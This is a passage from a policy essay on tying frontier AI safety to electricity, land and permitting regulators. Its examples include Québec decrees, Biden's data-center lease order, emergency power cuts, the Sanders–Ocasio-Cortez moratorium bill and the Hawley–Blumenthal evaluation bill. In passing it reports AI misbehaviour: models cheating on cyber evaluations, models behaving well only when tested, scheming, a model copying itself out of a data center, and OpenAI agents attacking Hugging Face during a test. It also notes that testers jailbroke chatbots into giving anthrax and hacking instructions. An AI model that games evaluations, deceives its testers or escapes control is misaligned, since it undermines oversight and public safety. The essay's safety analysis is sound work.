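A court has limited how far Québec's government can steer these rates. In January 2026 the cabinet adopted two decrees, one indicating a minimum price for miners and the other a method for pricing data centers' power. Hydro-Québec then proposed a new rate for data centers and a rate adjustment for blockchains (2026). Mining and data center companies sued, and on October 26 Judge Elif Oral of the Superior Court annulled both decrees. Droit-inc's *Jusqu'où Québec peut-il guider la Régie de l'énergie?* (2026) explains that the law lets the government tell the Régie about its economic, social and environmental concerns, which the Régie must take into account. The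 judge found that the cabinet had gone further and dictated the result or the means of reaching it. Hydro-Québec still plans to seek the higher rates, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Hydro-Québec to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling* (2026). A government that wanted AI safety terms in an electricity tariff could likewise raise the concern, but the Régie would decide what to do about it.

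### Federal land with security and testing terms

A government that leases out its own land avoids much of this trouble. President Biden tried this with Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. He directed the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each that they could lease to companies for frontier AI data centers and clean power plants to supply them. He wanted the data centers running by the end of 2027.

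*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), an order published in the Federal Register, would have made AI safety part of a land deal. It required applicants to describe the frontier training they planned to do at the site and to submit a lab security plan, including controls on access for staff and materials. It defined a frontier data center as one that could, within a reasonable time, develop a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art in either performance or the computation used. This definition avoids the problem with megawatt thresholds, but it would have required officials to judge what each site could train.

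The departments would then have written safety terms into the leases. Tenants would have had to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security that covered model weights as well as buildings and equipment. Protecting the weights matters because anyone who steals them can run the model without paying for its training or keeping the developer's safeguards. The Commerce Department would have identified the standards through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the AI Safety Institute, a small NIST body set up to test advanced models.

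The companies that owned or operated the data centers also had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department, acting through the AI Safety Institute, to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" to assess national-security and other significant risks. The duty covered every model that anyone developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site, including models trained elsewhere. Tenants also had to report their investors, exclude anyone to whom the Defense or Energy Secretary objected on national-security grounds, and help with recurring assessments of their models' national-security implications.

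These are the most specific AI safety terms that any of the four designs has produced, but they set no standard that a model had to meet. A company that signed the memorandum agreed to cooperate with testing, but the order did not require it to postpone training or withhold a model if the evaluators found something alarming. The Defense Department had a year to issue security regulations with penalties, and the Energy Department was to impose much the same rules on its own sites. Those regulations would have protected the computing hardware but would not have covered how the models behaved. The secretaries could also drop lease terms that they judged inconsistent with their legal authority, national security or the public interest.

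Companies could avoid all of this by building on private land, as Related Digital did in Saline, so the order had to make federal sites attractive. Its main offer was speed, with a goal of issuing every construction permit by the end of 2025. In return, besides cooperating with testing, a tenant had to buy enough new clean power to match its use hour by hour, pay for any transmission lines the site needed, plan to use American-made chips, and offer spare computing capacity to small firms. Each demand had its own supporters, but together they made the land less valuable to companies, which weakened the government's leverage over safety.

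The departments were supposed to announce the winning proposals by June 30, 2025. There appears to be no public record of a lease signed under the order. President Trump revoked the order on July 23 (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*) and replaced it with one on data center permitting (Federal Register, 2025). The new order offered qualifying projects loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives. The Commerce Department had renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

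Biden's version lasted 190 days. A signed lease would probably have survived longer, because a contract is harder for a president to cancel than an executive order. The government still owns the land, so a later administration could put evaluation terms into new leases. That administration would face the same competition from private sites, and its successor could change the policy before any leases were signed.

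### Cutting power in an emergency

Emergency curtailment requires little of a developer before an emergency. The developer accepts a contract and equipment that let the utility cut its power, and may also provide a list of the computing that can stop without hurting anyone. The utility tests the equipment. It withholds electricity only while an emergency lasts.

Grid operators already cut off customers when they run short of power. Supply and demand on a grid must match every second. If demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the current falls below its normal 60 cycles a second. If it falls far enough, power plants disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse. The operator first calls on reserves, imports and customers who have agreed to cut back. If that fails, it orders each local utility to cut demand by a certain number of megawatts. The utility's dispatchers open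 circuit breakers at substations, usually by remote control, and each breaker cuts power to everyone on a line. They try to spare the lines that serve hospitals, and they rotate the outages so that no neighborhood stays dark for long. Relays also cut some lines automatically if the frequency falls too fast for people to react.

At the worst point of a winter storm in February 2021, the Texas grid operator ERCOT had to cut about 20,000 megawatts of demand. Utilities had so many lines switched off that they often could not rotate the outages, and some households went without heat for days.

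A campus with its own high-voltage connection is easier to cut off than a neighborhood, because disconnecting it need not affect anyone nearby. Michigan has already made Saline the first to be cut off. A Texas law passed in 2025 also lets utilities cut new loads of 75 megawatts or more during this kind of emergency.

Some AI safety advocates see grid regulation as a ready-made tool. In *Ulrik Horn's Shortform*, Horn, a self-described expert on the electric grid, argues that government bodies could plausibly require a "kill switch" for data centers on grounds of grid health, and that the military, which pays close attention to the grid, could then have access to it. He also sees an advantage in how little public attention electricity rules attract. He seems to be right that regulators could require the equipment, since FERC has asked PJM why its rules do not require remote disconnection. But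 his point about attention no longer holds, since data centers are now the subject of local moratoria and ballot measures across the country. Low public attention is also an odd thing to want for a shutdown power that could cut off a hospital's computers and that the public would need to trust.

Backup generators make cutting a data center's grid power much less effective for AI safety than for managing power shortages. A campus that switches to its own diesel generators stops drawing power from the grid, as the operator needs, but its computers keep running. In July 2024, after a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia, data centers using about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power almost at once, without anyone ordering it. The sudden drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, and operators had to act to bring it down. Any plan to disconnect a gigawatt campus would have to prepare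 for a similar voltage rise.

Backup generators protect some sites from a power cut more than others. By the estimate given earlier, Saline's could carry about 3% of its load, so cutting its grid supply would stop almost all training there. Ordinary cloud data centers usually have enough generators to run the whole building, with fuel for a day or more. Many hospitals, banks and government offices keep their systems in these data centers. A power cut therefore works best on a campus that only trains models. On a shared site, the generators would keep a dangerous system running, and ordering them off too would take hospital records offline.

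Shutting down a data center can interrupt public services. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, led officials to shut down the site. More than 600 government systems went offline, including postal banking services, and some took weeks to return. The site's managers knew exactly which systems they were turning off, whereas a utility dispatcher cutting power to stop an AI model would know only how many megawatts the site was using.

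Advocates of using the power supply to govern AI safety want data centers to sort their computing in advance into work that can stop and work that can't. Training can usually stop, because developers save copies of a half-trained model at regular intervals. If the power is cut suddenly, they usually lose only the work since the last copy and can resume later. A finished model serving a hospital or an emergency service needs to keep running. The operator would have to do the sorting, because the utility can't tell what the computers are running. And if critical customers made a site harder to disconnect, a developer could protect its training runs by renting a few racks to a hospital.

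Québec's two hours of notice suits a planned reduction in mining, but it would be too slow if someone were stealing a model or if a model were copying itself. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. It could be copied out of a data center in about 27 minutes over a ten-gigabit connection, which is modest for such a facility. Cutting the power after that would stop only the copy still running there.

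A safety order would therefore need to come without warning, cover the site's generators as well as its grid supply, and rest on good evidence that it targets the right building. Advocates would limit such orders to declared emergencies, or to cases where a security or AI safety authority certifies that a site is materially enabling an ongoing threat. They also want time limits, records and a review afterward. These safeguards make abuse less likely, but they take time, and the case for cutting power is strongest when there is little time to act.

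### A ban on new data centers

Under the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, Congress itself, rather than a regulator, would block AI data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the bill on March 25, 2026. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). Neither chamber appears to have voted on it.

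The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centers from the day it became law, including projects already under way. No agency would have to judge whether a particular data center was dangerous, so the objection that energy officials lack expertise largely doesn't apply. Someone would still have to decide which buildings count as AI data centers.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would cover a site that meets either of two tests. The first covers any site with a peak load above 20 megawatts that can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid. Two of the eight-chip H100 servers described earlier would exceed 20 kilowatts in one rack, so almost any modern AI site of that size would qualify, while a steel mill would not. The second covers sites where companies develop or operate AI models "at scale", with no minimum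 load. It could catch a developer who splits a training run among several 15-megawatt buildings, but the bill does not define "at scale", so courts would have to decide what that means.

Lifting the ban would take new federal law of three kinds:

- The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
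- The economic gains of AI and robotics would have to benefit workers, through policies that prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth with the public.
- Each new or upgraded data center would have to avoid raising electricity bills or harming the environment, get no public subsidy, create union jobs, and win the approval of the communities it affects.

Congress would also have to end the moratorium expressly. Only the first of these laws deals directly with dangerous models. If Congress created a strong AI safety regulator but could not agree on how to share the companies' wealth, the moratorium would stay in place, although a later Congress could repeal it at any time.

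The safety law it calls for would also apply only to products before release, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without approval. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that such a law might not have covered.

The bill would slow growth in computing power, but existing campuses, including the country's largest, could keep operating. A one-gigawatt site with Blackwell chips could do about fifteen runs of 10²⁷ operations a year, and the bill would not stop any of them. Developers could also keep improving their training methods and data, which makes models more capable without new construction.

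The word "upgrading" could make the ban much stronger. The bill counts server racks as part of a data center but does not define an upgrade. If replacing old racks with new ones counts, companies could not install a new generation of chips in their existing buildings, and they would benefit only slowly from efficiency gains that reduce the power a training run needs. If it doesn't count, they could increase their computing power several times over without new construction. A court would probably have to settle this, after companies had already spent heavily based on their preferred interpretation.

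The Energy Department would check compliance through subpoenas, written questions and inspections, and could make future permits depend on it. It would also publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, covering its finances, energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages and subsidies. The list does not include the models trained there, the size of the training runs or the results of safety tests.

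In Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders says that Congress is far behind in understanding AI and that the country needs time for a serious public debate first. Ocasio-Cortez blames the lack of federal law for harms that people already suffer, including surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills. The bill's findings rely heavily on people concerned with AI safety. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A ban on building appeals to people who share those fears because construction sites are easy to see, which makes it far easier to verify than a ban on training.

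The bill's sponsors also cite the heads of two leading AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said they would support slowing down, provided other countries did the same. Critics object mainly for the same reason, arguing that a ban in the United States alone would hand the lead to China or move the data centers abroad. To prevent this, the bill would forbid exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. That would make moving much harder, since most of the best AI chips come from American companies. But it would not reach chips already abroad or those China makes itself, and it would cut off allies whose cooperation any international slowdown would need.

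Some of the doubts come from a concern for AI safety itself. A construction ban would protect the companies that already own the largest campuses, because newcomers could not build their own to compete. Companies short of computing power might also cut safety research before they cut training. And if chips keep improving during the ban, developers could build much faster once Congress lifted it, leaving regulators less time to prepare for a jump in capabilities. These effects are plausible, but their size can only be guessed, because no country has tried a ban like this on frontier AI.

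People who favor using energy policy for AI safety also worry about the source of their political support. Voters angry about electricity bills may want fewer data centers and have no particular interest in how the remaining ones train their models. If Congress or the utilities solved the problem of high bills, much of the pressure for a moratorium could disappear before anyone had written the safety law.

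## Whether energy and land agencies have the expertise

Officials can ban construction without judging any particular AI model, but most other ways of tying AI safety to power and land approvals require some technical judgment. If a grid connection depends on a safety plan, someone has to tell a good plan from a bad one, and if it depends on outside testing, someone has to choose the testers and understand their results. Critics are right that energy and land agencies can't do this today. It is harder to say whether they could learn. American pipeline and power grid regulators both had to learn cybersecurity, with very different results.

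### What testing a frontier model takes

Britain's AI Security Institute, a research body inside the government's science department, has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year (about $88 million) and priority access to public supercomputers. Its researchers come from universities, intelligence agencies and AI companies.

Testers first need access to the model, preferably before release, while the developer can still fix what they find. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so testers also need either a version without those safeguards or a way around them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them instructions for making anthrax. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest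 ChatGPT model.

Next they measure what the model can do. When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on hacking, it used 95 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average and Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In two of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours.

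These numbers are easy to misread. With only ten attempts, a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56% would fit the result. A model may also do better if the testers pay for more computing time. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the AI Security Institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Models can also cheat, for example by finding the answer without doing the task, and in July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore has to read the records of each attempt and decide which successes count.

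Testing for biological risks also requires secrecy. A typical test checks whether a model can answer questions that would delay someone trying to make a pathogen, or whether beginners get further with its help. Specialists have to write the questions, and a good list of them would be useful to an attacker. Some of the relevant knowledge about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons is classified, so some testers need security clearances.

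Judging a model before it is finished would require training logs, which record how its error rate and test scores change during a run, the data used to train it and the behavior its developers reward. The British institute may not have these logs. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train the top models, while the institute says that companies give it privileged access to their development approaches. Both could be true if companies discuss their methods but do not share records of particular runs. The institute has no regulatory power to demand more information.

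The work can be fast. The institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, though it may have had access before the announcement. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and calls that inadequate (IFP), while The New York Times puts it at about $10 million for 2026. CAISI still has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (Digital Watch, *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*).

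### Who works at commissions and planning offices

The country's 51 utility commissions, including the one in Washington, D.C., employ 8,126 people, according to an undated count in Mitnick's *8,126 Staff*. California has 940 and Rhode Island has 10. Many of these employees work on railroads, water, or oil and gas wells. The table compares the British institute's figures with those for six western and plains states from the Montana Legislature's *Regional Public Service Commission/Public Utility Commission Fast Facts* (2024). Three of the budgets cover two years, so the table shows half of each.

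| Body | Staff | Budget per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | 100+ technical | about $88 million |
| Washington commission | 150 | $75.3 million |
| Oregon commission | 130 | $52.5 million |
| Idaho commission | 55 | $7.0 million |
| North Dakota commission | 43 | $10.6 million |
| Wyoming commission | 38 | $7.8 million |
| South Dakota commission | 31 | $4.8 million |

The obstacle for utility commissions is expertise more than size, since CAISI tests frontier models on less money than Oregon spends regulating utilities. Commission staff are mostly lawyers, accountants, economists and engineers hired to review rates, power plants and grid plans. *The People Element*, a study by Ciulla, Cross-Call and colleagues (2022) for the energy nonprofit RMI, found that about 45% of commissioners are attorneys and that only about 40% of states require commissioners to have any background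 in a relevant industry or subject. Many commissioners arrive without much experience even of utilities and depend on their staff to explain them.

Those staff already have too much to do. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, estimates in *The Affordability and Climate Agendas Run Through State Regulators* that the commissions oversee $200 billion of utility spending a year, or about $25 million for each person Mitnick counted. Utilities can afford more engineers, lawyers and consultants than the commissions that check their figures. A Texas legislative commission found that the state's utility commission needed more staff just to analyze utility-sector data independently. Oklahoma's commission is one of the largest in the country, but its utilities division was at least four people short in August 2025 as rate cases piled up, according to OK Energy Today's *Regulator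 worried about growing number of rate cases before Corporation Commission* (2025).

Commissions can build new skills but can also lose them. Colorado's commission has a small research unit for emerging issues. Federal stimulus money helped expand it to about eight people in 2009–10, but by the end of 2019 nobody worked there. The commission has since started rebuilding it, Ciulla and colleagues report.

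Planning offices are smaller still. The United States has roughly 45,000 urban and regional planners, about 70% of whom work for local governments. The country has nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so they average less than one planner each. Large counties have whole departments, while places like Saline Township tend to rely on part-time officials and hired consultants. Planners study land-use law, traffic, drainage and environmental review, which would not help them decide whether a model could assist a bioterrorist, and nobody has seriously proposed giving them that job.

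Hiring good evaluators at every commission would be wasteful, even if it were possible. Ten at each of the 51 commissions would total 510, about five times the British institute's technical staff, and many would be testing the same few models. A commission could instead rely on a specialist body's findings, if it has access to them. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results.

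### Pipeline security at the Transportation Security Administration

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, and made it responsible for security in all transportation, including pipelines. A 2007 law told TSA to issue pipeline security regulations if it thought them appropriate, but the agency relied on voluntary guidelines instead.

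*Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees pipeline security. More than 2.7 million miles of pipeline carry oil, gas and other hazardous products around the country. TSA's pipeline branch had 14 full-time staff in 2012 and 2013, one in 2014, and six a year from 2015 to 2018. It carried out no reviews of pipeline companies' security policies in 2014, but completed 23 in the first ten months of fiscal year 2018.

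The auditors also doubted whether the staff had the right skills. Six of the ten pipeline operators they interviewed, and three of the five industry representatives, thought a lack of cybersecurity expertise might keep TSA from fully assessing companies' defenses. TSA had no workforce plan that identified the skills it needed. It ranked pipelines by risk with a tool it had last updated in 2014, and the tool's written method did not specifically account for cyberattacks.

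TSA also let the companies decide which of their facilities were critical, and it inspected only those. Operators of at least 34 of the 100 most important pipeline systems said they had none. TSA officials replied that companies knew their own systems best and that some had enough backup capacity for no single facility to be critical. But three of the ten operators told GAO that some companies might be exploiting the vague criteria. An AI developer that decided for itself whether a campus was a "frontier training site" would have the same opportunity.

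TSA's pipeline security team had five employees in February 2019, according to FCW's *TSA's pipeline security team has five employees* (2019). TSA planned to train some of its general inspectors to help, but an official could not say how many.

On May 7, 2021, criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half of the East Coast's fuel, and demanded a ransom. They got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and filling stations across the Southeast ran out of fuel. Colonial had put off a voluntary cybersecurity review by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), citing the pandemic and an office move.

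Within weeks, on May 27, TSA ordered operators of critical pipelines to report cyberattacks within 12 hours, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their defenses with its guidelines. A second order, in July, required specific protections. Operators complained that some of these protections suited office computers better than the industrial equipment that runs a pipeline, and in 2022 TSA replaced the order with one that set goals and gave companies more choice about how to meet them. It proposed permanent regulations in November 2024. Until they take effect, the rules depend on emergency orders that TSA has to keep renewing.

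This episode gives critics of piggybacking a strong argument. TSA had the legal power and an explicit security mission, which is more than any utility commission has for AI, and it still let its pipeline branch shrink to one person because it prioritized airports. But the episode doesn't prove that such an agency can't acquire expertise. Although it took a disaster to make TSA act, the agency then quickly wrote binding rules with help from the government's cybersecurity agency and corrected them after a year.

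### How electricity regulators learned cybersecurity

The electricity industry got binding cybersecurity rules more than a decade before pipelines did. The steps were as follows.

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. NERC, whose standards were then voluntary, had adopted a temporary cybersecurity standard the same month. On August 8, 2005, President Bush signed the Energy Policy Act, which let FERC approve and enforce mandatory reliability standards. Congress included cybersecurity in the statute's definition of reliability, which made clear that the regulators' authority covered hacking. The act told FERC to certify one organization to write the standards, and FERC chose NERC in July 2006.

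NERC submitted eight Critical Infrastructure Protection standards the next month. They required power companies to list the computers essential to the grid, restrict physical and network access to them, vet and train staff, and plan for attacks. FERC approved the standards in January 2008, 29 months after the statute, but told NERC to remove wording that let companies apply "reasonable business judgment" to the requirements. Companies had to comply in stages, and many did not have to be ready for a full audit until mid-2010, almost five years after the statute.

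Like TSA, NERC had left companies to decide which of their own assets were critical. In April 2009 its chief security officer, Michael Assante, wrote to the industry that only 31% of the companies answering a survey had listed any. In 2013 FERC approved a new version of NERC's standards that sorted grid systems into high, medium and low impact by fixed criteria. The main requirements took effect in July 2016, so closing this obvious loophole took 11 years.

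Regulators do enforce the rules. In 2019 NERC published a $10 million penalty against a utility, which the press identified as Duke Energy, for 127 violations. FERC has had an office for infrastructure security since 2012. So energy regulators can take on a technical subject that many of their engineers knew little about, and supporters of piggybacking are right to cite this as their best precedent.

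NERC's experience with cybersecurity transfers only partly to AI. An attack on a control room can black out a city, so cybersecurity was always part of keeping the grid running. NERC could also recruit people to draft the rules from the power companies, whose staff operated the equipment. The people who understand frontier models mostly work for AI developers. NERC's plan to register large data centers will give it a relationship with their owners and operators, but their staff will mainly know power and cooling.

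The parts of AI safety closest to NERC's experience are physical security and protection against hackers. A rule requiring data centers to control who enters the server halls, or to isolate the networks that manage cooling and backup power, would closely resemble rules NERC already enforces. Protecting model weights from theft would be further from NERC's current work, because the weights sit on the developer's own computers, but the skills overlap. Testing what a model knows about biology, or whether it deceives its testers, has almost nothing in common with NERC's security work.

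Speed is another difficulty. If regulators had started work when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and moved as fast as FERC and NERC did, they would not reach full audits until late 2027. AI would have changed several times by then, whereas a substation built in 2005 was much the same in 2010.

### The Energy Department and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Unlike the energy regulators, the US Energy Department doesn't set power rates or approve grid connections for data centers. FERC is formally part of the department but decides its cases independently. Much of the department's budget goes to nuclear weapons, which three of its laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain. The laboratories have staff with security clearances, some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and long experience working out how a hostile country or group might build a weapon.

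Some of that experience already helps AI developers. In 2024 the department's nuclear security agency began testing Anthropic's Claude models to see whether they could reveal dangerous nuclear information. The agency and Anthropic later developed a filter that separates harmful conversations about nuclear technology from ordinary ones, such as students' questions about reactors. Anthropic could not easily have done this alone, because its employees generally aren't allowed to know which details are secret.

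The laboratories also do research on biology and cybersecurity. They are less obviously qualified to study loss-of-control risks, such as a model behaving well only because it detects that it is being tested. The British institute has a team studying the closely related question of whether the monitoring systems inside AI companies would catch a misbehaving model.

On September 29, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) proposed putting AI evaluation in the Energy Department. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

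The department would have 90 days to set up the program. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, weights and training data, along with detailed information about its training. The British institute cannot demand as much. The program would offer classified tests by teams as skilled as real attackers, arrange independent assessments where feasible, and give each developer a formal report. It would look for signs of weapons use, threats to critical infrastructure, scheming (an AI system's attempts to deceive the people who run it) and loss of control. It would also look for "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, subjects on which weapons scientists have no special knowledge.

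Nobody could release a covered model without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. That minimum is small for a large developer, about the cost of renting a one-gigawatt campus for 40 minutes at the prices used earlier. A court could set a higher fine, and the ban on release would probably matter more.

The bill does not require models to pass the tests, so a company that cooperated could release its model even if the tests went badly, unless Congress passed another law. Like the safety law that the moratorium bill calls for, the release ban would not cover internal use. The bill's definition of loss of control covers systems that operate beyond the scope their designers intended, which is broad enough to include the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. But the bill creates no duty to report such an event, so the department would have to find out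 about it before it could ask about it.

Within 360 days the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing, monitoring AI hardware and whether to create a new agency. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. The seven-year limit means that is not certain, but an agency that held developers' training data and test results would be the obvious candidate to become the regulator.

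The bill would give the Energy Department a new legal power over AI developers because of what its scientists know. This isn't strictly piggybacking, since the bill doesn't use grid connections, leases or building permits. Its weak point is funding, because it provides no new money and doesn't mention the laboratories. An earlier proposal, U.S. Congress' *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), would have given the department $2.4 billion a year for a much broader AI program, but it never became law. Without an appropriation, the department would have to take experts for the evaluation program from its other work, including the nuclear stockpile.

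## Pressure from economic-development interests

Suppose a utility commission hired good AI evaluators, and they advised it to withhold power from a new campus until the developer fixed its safety plan. The commissioners would have to defend the delay to a governor who may have appointed them and may already have announced the jobs. Capture means that a regulator comes to put the interests of those it regulates, or of their allies, above the public's. Most of the pressure on energy and land agencies comes from governors, chambers of commerce, utilities and counties, who want the campus for reasons that have little to do with AI. This differs from the usual picture of capture in AI policy, in which AI companies lobby safety officials, because energy and land agencies have no such officials.

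### Who gains from a new campus

A regulated utility earns its profit mainly on what it builds. The commission sets rates high enough to repay the utility's unrecovered investment, called the rate base, over time with a return on top. The Saline campus needs a new $300 million substation. The property owner is advancing $40 million, and DTE plans to add the other $260 million to its rate base, according to the *Brief of Appellants* (2026) that Michigan Environmental Council, NRDC and Sierra Club filed in a court challenge to the approval. If shareholders put up half of that $260 million and earn about 10% on it, as is typical for an American utility, the substation would bring them roughly $13 million in its first year.

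The campus would also lead DTE to build more power plants, because Michigan requires utilities to match a rising share of their sales with renewable energy. DTE estimated that meeting the extra requirement with solar alone would take 3.2 gigawatts of new solar, more than it owns today, although it assumed only about 1.8 gigawatts when it modeled customer savings.

Counties and cities want the tax revenue from data centers, which supply more than a third of the general fund in Loudoun County, Virginia, the industry's largest hub. The county government that receives this money also decides where new data centers may go. Construction unions want the jobs that data centers create. When leaders of Virginia's Senate tried to cut back the state's tax exemption for data centers this year, members of the House resisted because the electrical trades opposed the change, according to Heatmap's *How Virginia,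 Texas, and Other States Are Starting to Regulate Data Centers*.

Pressure to support economic development can affect even commissioners who aren't corrupt. Nic Gladd, an energy lawyer, told Latitude Media in 2025 that when state commissions considered large new customers, they had mostly looked at how rates could "help facilitate and bring economic development". Dan Scripps, who chairs the Michigan commission, praised the Saline order for protecting customers while "supporting economic development". His case was reasonable, because a huge customer helps pay for power lines and plants that other customers would otherwise pay for alone.

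An approval is weak evidence of capture, because an independent commission might have approved the same project. The evidence is stronger if officials hide the terms, rush the decision, or accept weaker protections than they demanded elsewhere.

### Appointments, tax exemptions and non-disclosure agreements

Governors choose the utility commissioners in most states, and voters elect them in about ten. In Michigan, Governor Gretchen Whitmer had appointed all three commissioners. On December 3, 2025, fifteen days before they voted on the Saline contracts, she sent them a letter supporting the deal. The groups suing the commission call this rare, if not unprecedented. The letter isn't proof that she changed any votes, and an open letter is better than a private phone call, but commissioners who want another term depend on the governor to reappoint them.

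Elections can push commissioners the other way, though not always in time to affect a decision. In Georgia, the utility commission's staff challenged Georgia Power's forecast of up to 9.4 gigawatts of new demand over ten years, Latitude Media reported. In November 2025, after a campaign largely about electricity bills, voters replaced two of the five commissioners. After its staff settled with the utility, the commission voted 5–0 in December, before the winners took office, to approve about ten gigawatts of new capacity.

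Tax exemptions put pressure on regulators less directly. Virginia exempts data center equipment from sales tax if the company creates at least 50 jobs, and the state's legislative auditors put the cost at $928 million in fiscal year 2023. Michigan's exemption requires an investment of $250 million and 30 jobs. Once a legislature has given up that much money to attract data centers, an agency that blocks one could lose the state the jobs and investment it was trying to attract. Such exemptions are hard to remove. Heatmap reports that a bill to end Georgia's exemption failed to advance in the 2026 session.

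Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, partly so that landowners don't raise their prices. Officials may then spend months negotiating a project before residents hear of it. In Pima County, Arizona, an agreement kept the intended user of a campus called Project Blue secret until local reporters identified it as Amazon. A Georgia bill to ban these agreements did not pass any committee, according to Heatmap.

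These agreements would conflict directly with a disclosure rule, the mildest form of piggybacking, because in Pima County even the main user's name was secret.

### Seven weeks for the Saline power contracts

Glosser explains that in a normal utility case, other parties can demand documents and challenge the utility's evidence. Most major cases in Michigan take about ten months, and state law allows 270 days for one kind of long-term industrial contract. DTE asked for expedited approval of the Saline contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle, OpenAI Approved to Power Michigan Data Center* (2025). It filed on October 31, 2025, withdrew and refiled on November 3, and received unanimous approval by December 18.

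The public submitted more than 5,500 comments, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel on the MPSC Approving DTE’s Application* (2025), and the commission held an online hearing on December 3. But commenters can't request the spreadsheet behind a contract, as parties to a contested case can.

Nobody outside DTE and the commission could see the spreadsheet containing DTE's analysis of savings for other customers. Under a non-disclosure agreement, commission staff viewed the analysis and the full contracts on a read-only website that DTE controlled. The groups point out that analysts usually open such a file in its original software, where they can follow the formulas and change the assumptions, which the site did not allow. Scripps replied that the commission had reviewed all the redacted material and made sure that other customers would not pay, according to Planet Detroit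 (2025).

The commission was able to skip the hearing because it found that the contracts would not raise other customers' costs. The opponents dispute that finding in court. By DTE's figures, the substation will raise what other customers pay for delivery by almost $40 million in the first year. DTE expects the campus's payments to outweigh this, with savings that start near zero in 2026 and reach almost $300 million in 2029. But Michigan lets some businesses buy power from other suppliers and pay DTE only for delivery. The opponents say these businesses will pay the higher delivery charge and get none of the savings on generation.

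The Michigan Public Service Commission relied on a 1997 state Court of Appeals ruling, which it reads to mean that a contract needs no hearing if it does not raise rates immediately, even if the utility will probably ask for higher rates later because of it. The groups answer that the court was deferring to the commission's reading of the law, and that Michigan's Supreme Court has since ended that kind of deference. The commission says it has also approved contracts without a hearing for Ford, Fiat Chrysler and the University of Michigan, but none of those customers needed close to 1,383 megawatts.

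The commission did add protections that DTE had not offered, which is evidence that it did not simply do what the utility wanted. DTE then changed the wording of the most important one. The commission had told it to confirm that Green Chile's payments would cover the cost of serving the campus, so that other customers would not. Mathews (2026) reported in *AG Files Motion To Reopen "Conditional Approval" Of DTE Data Center Contracts* that DTE's January letter confirmed only that "the aggregate revenues generated by the customer" would cover the cost. Attorney General Dana Nessel objected that DTE could meet this promise over 19 years while other customers subsidized the campus in the early years. DTE insisted that it had accepted the conditions, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan AG keeps pressure on MPSC over its approval* (2026).

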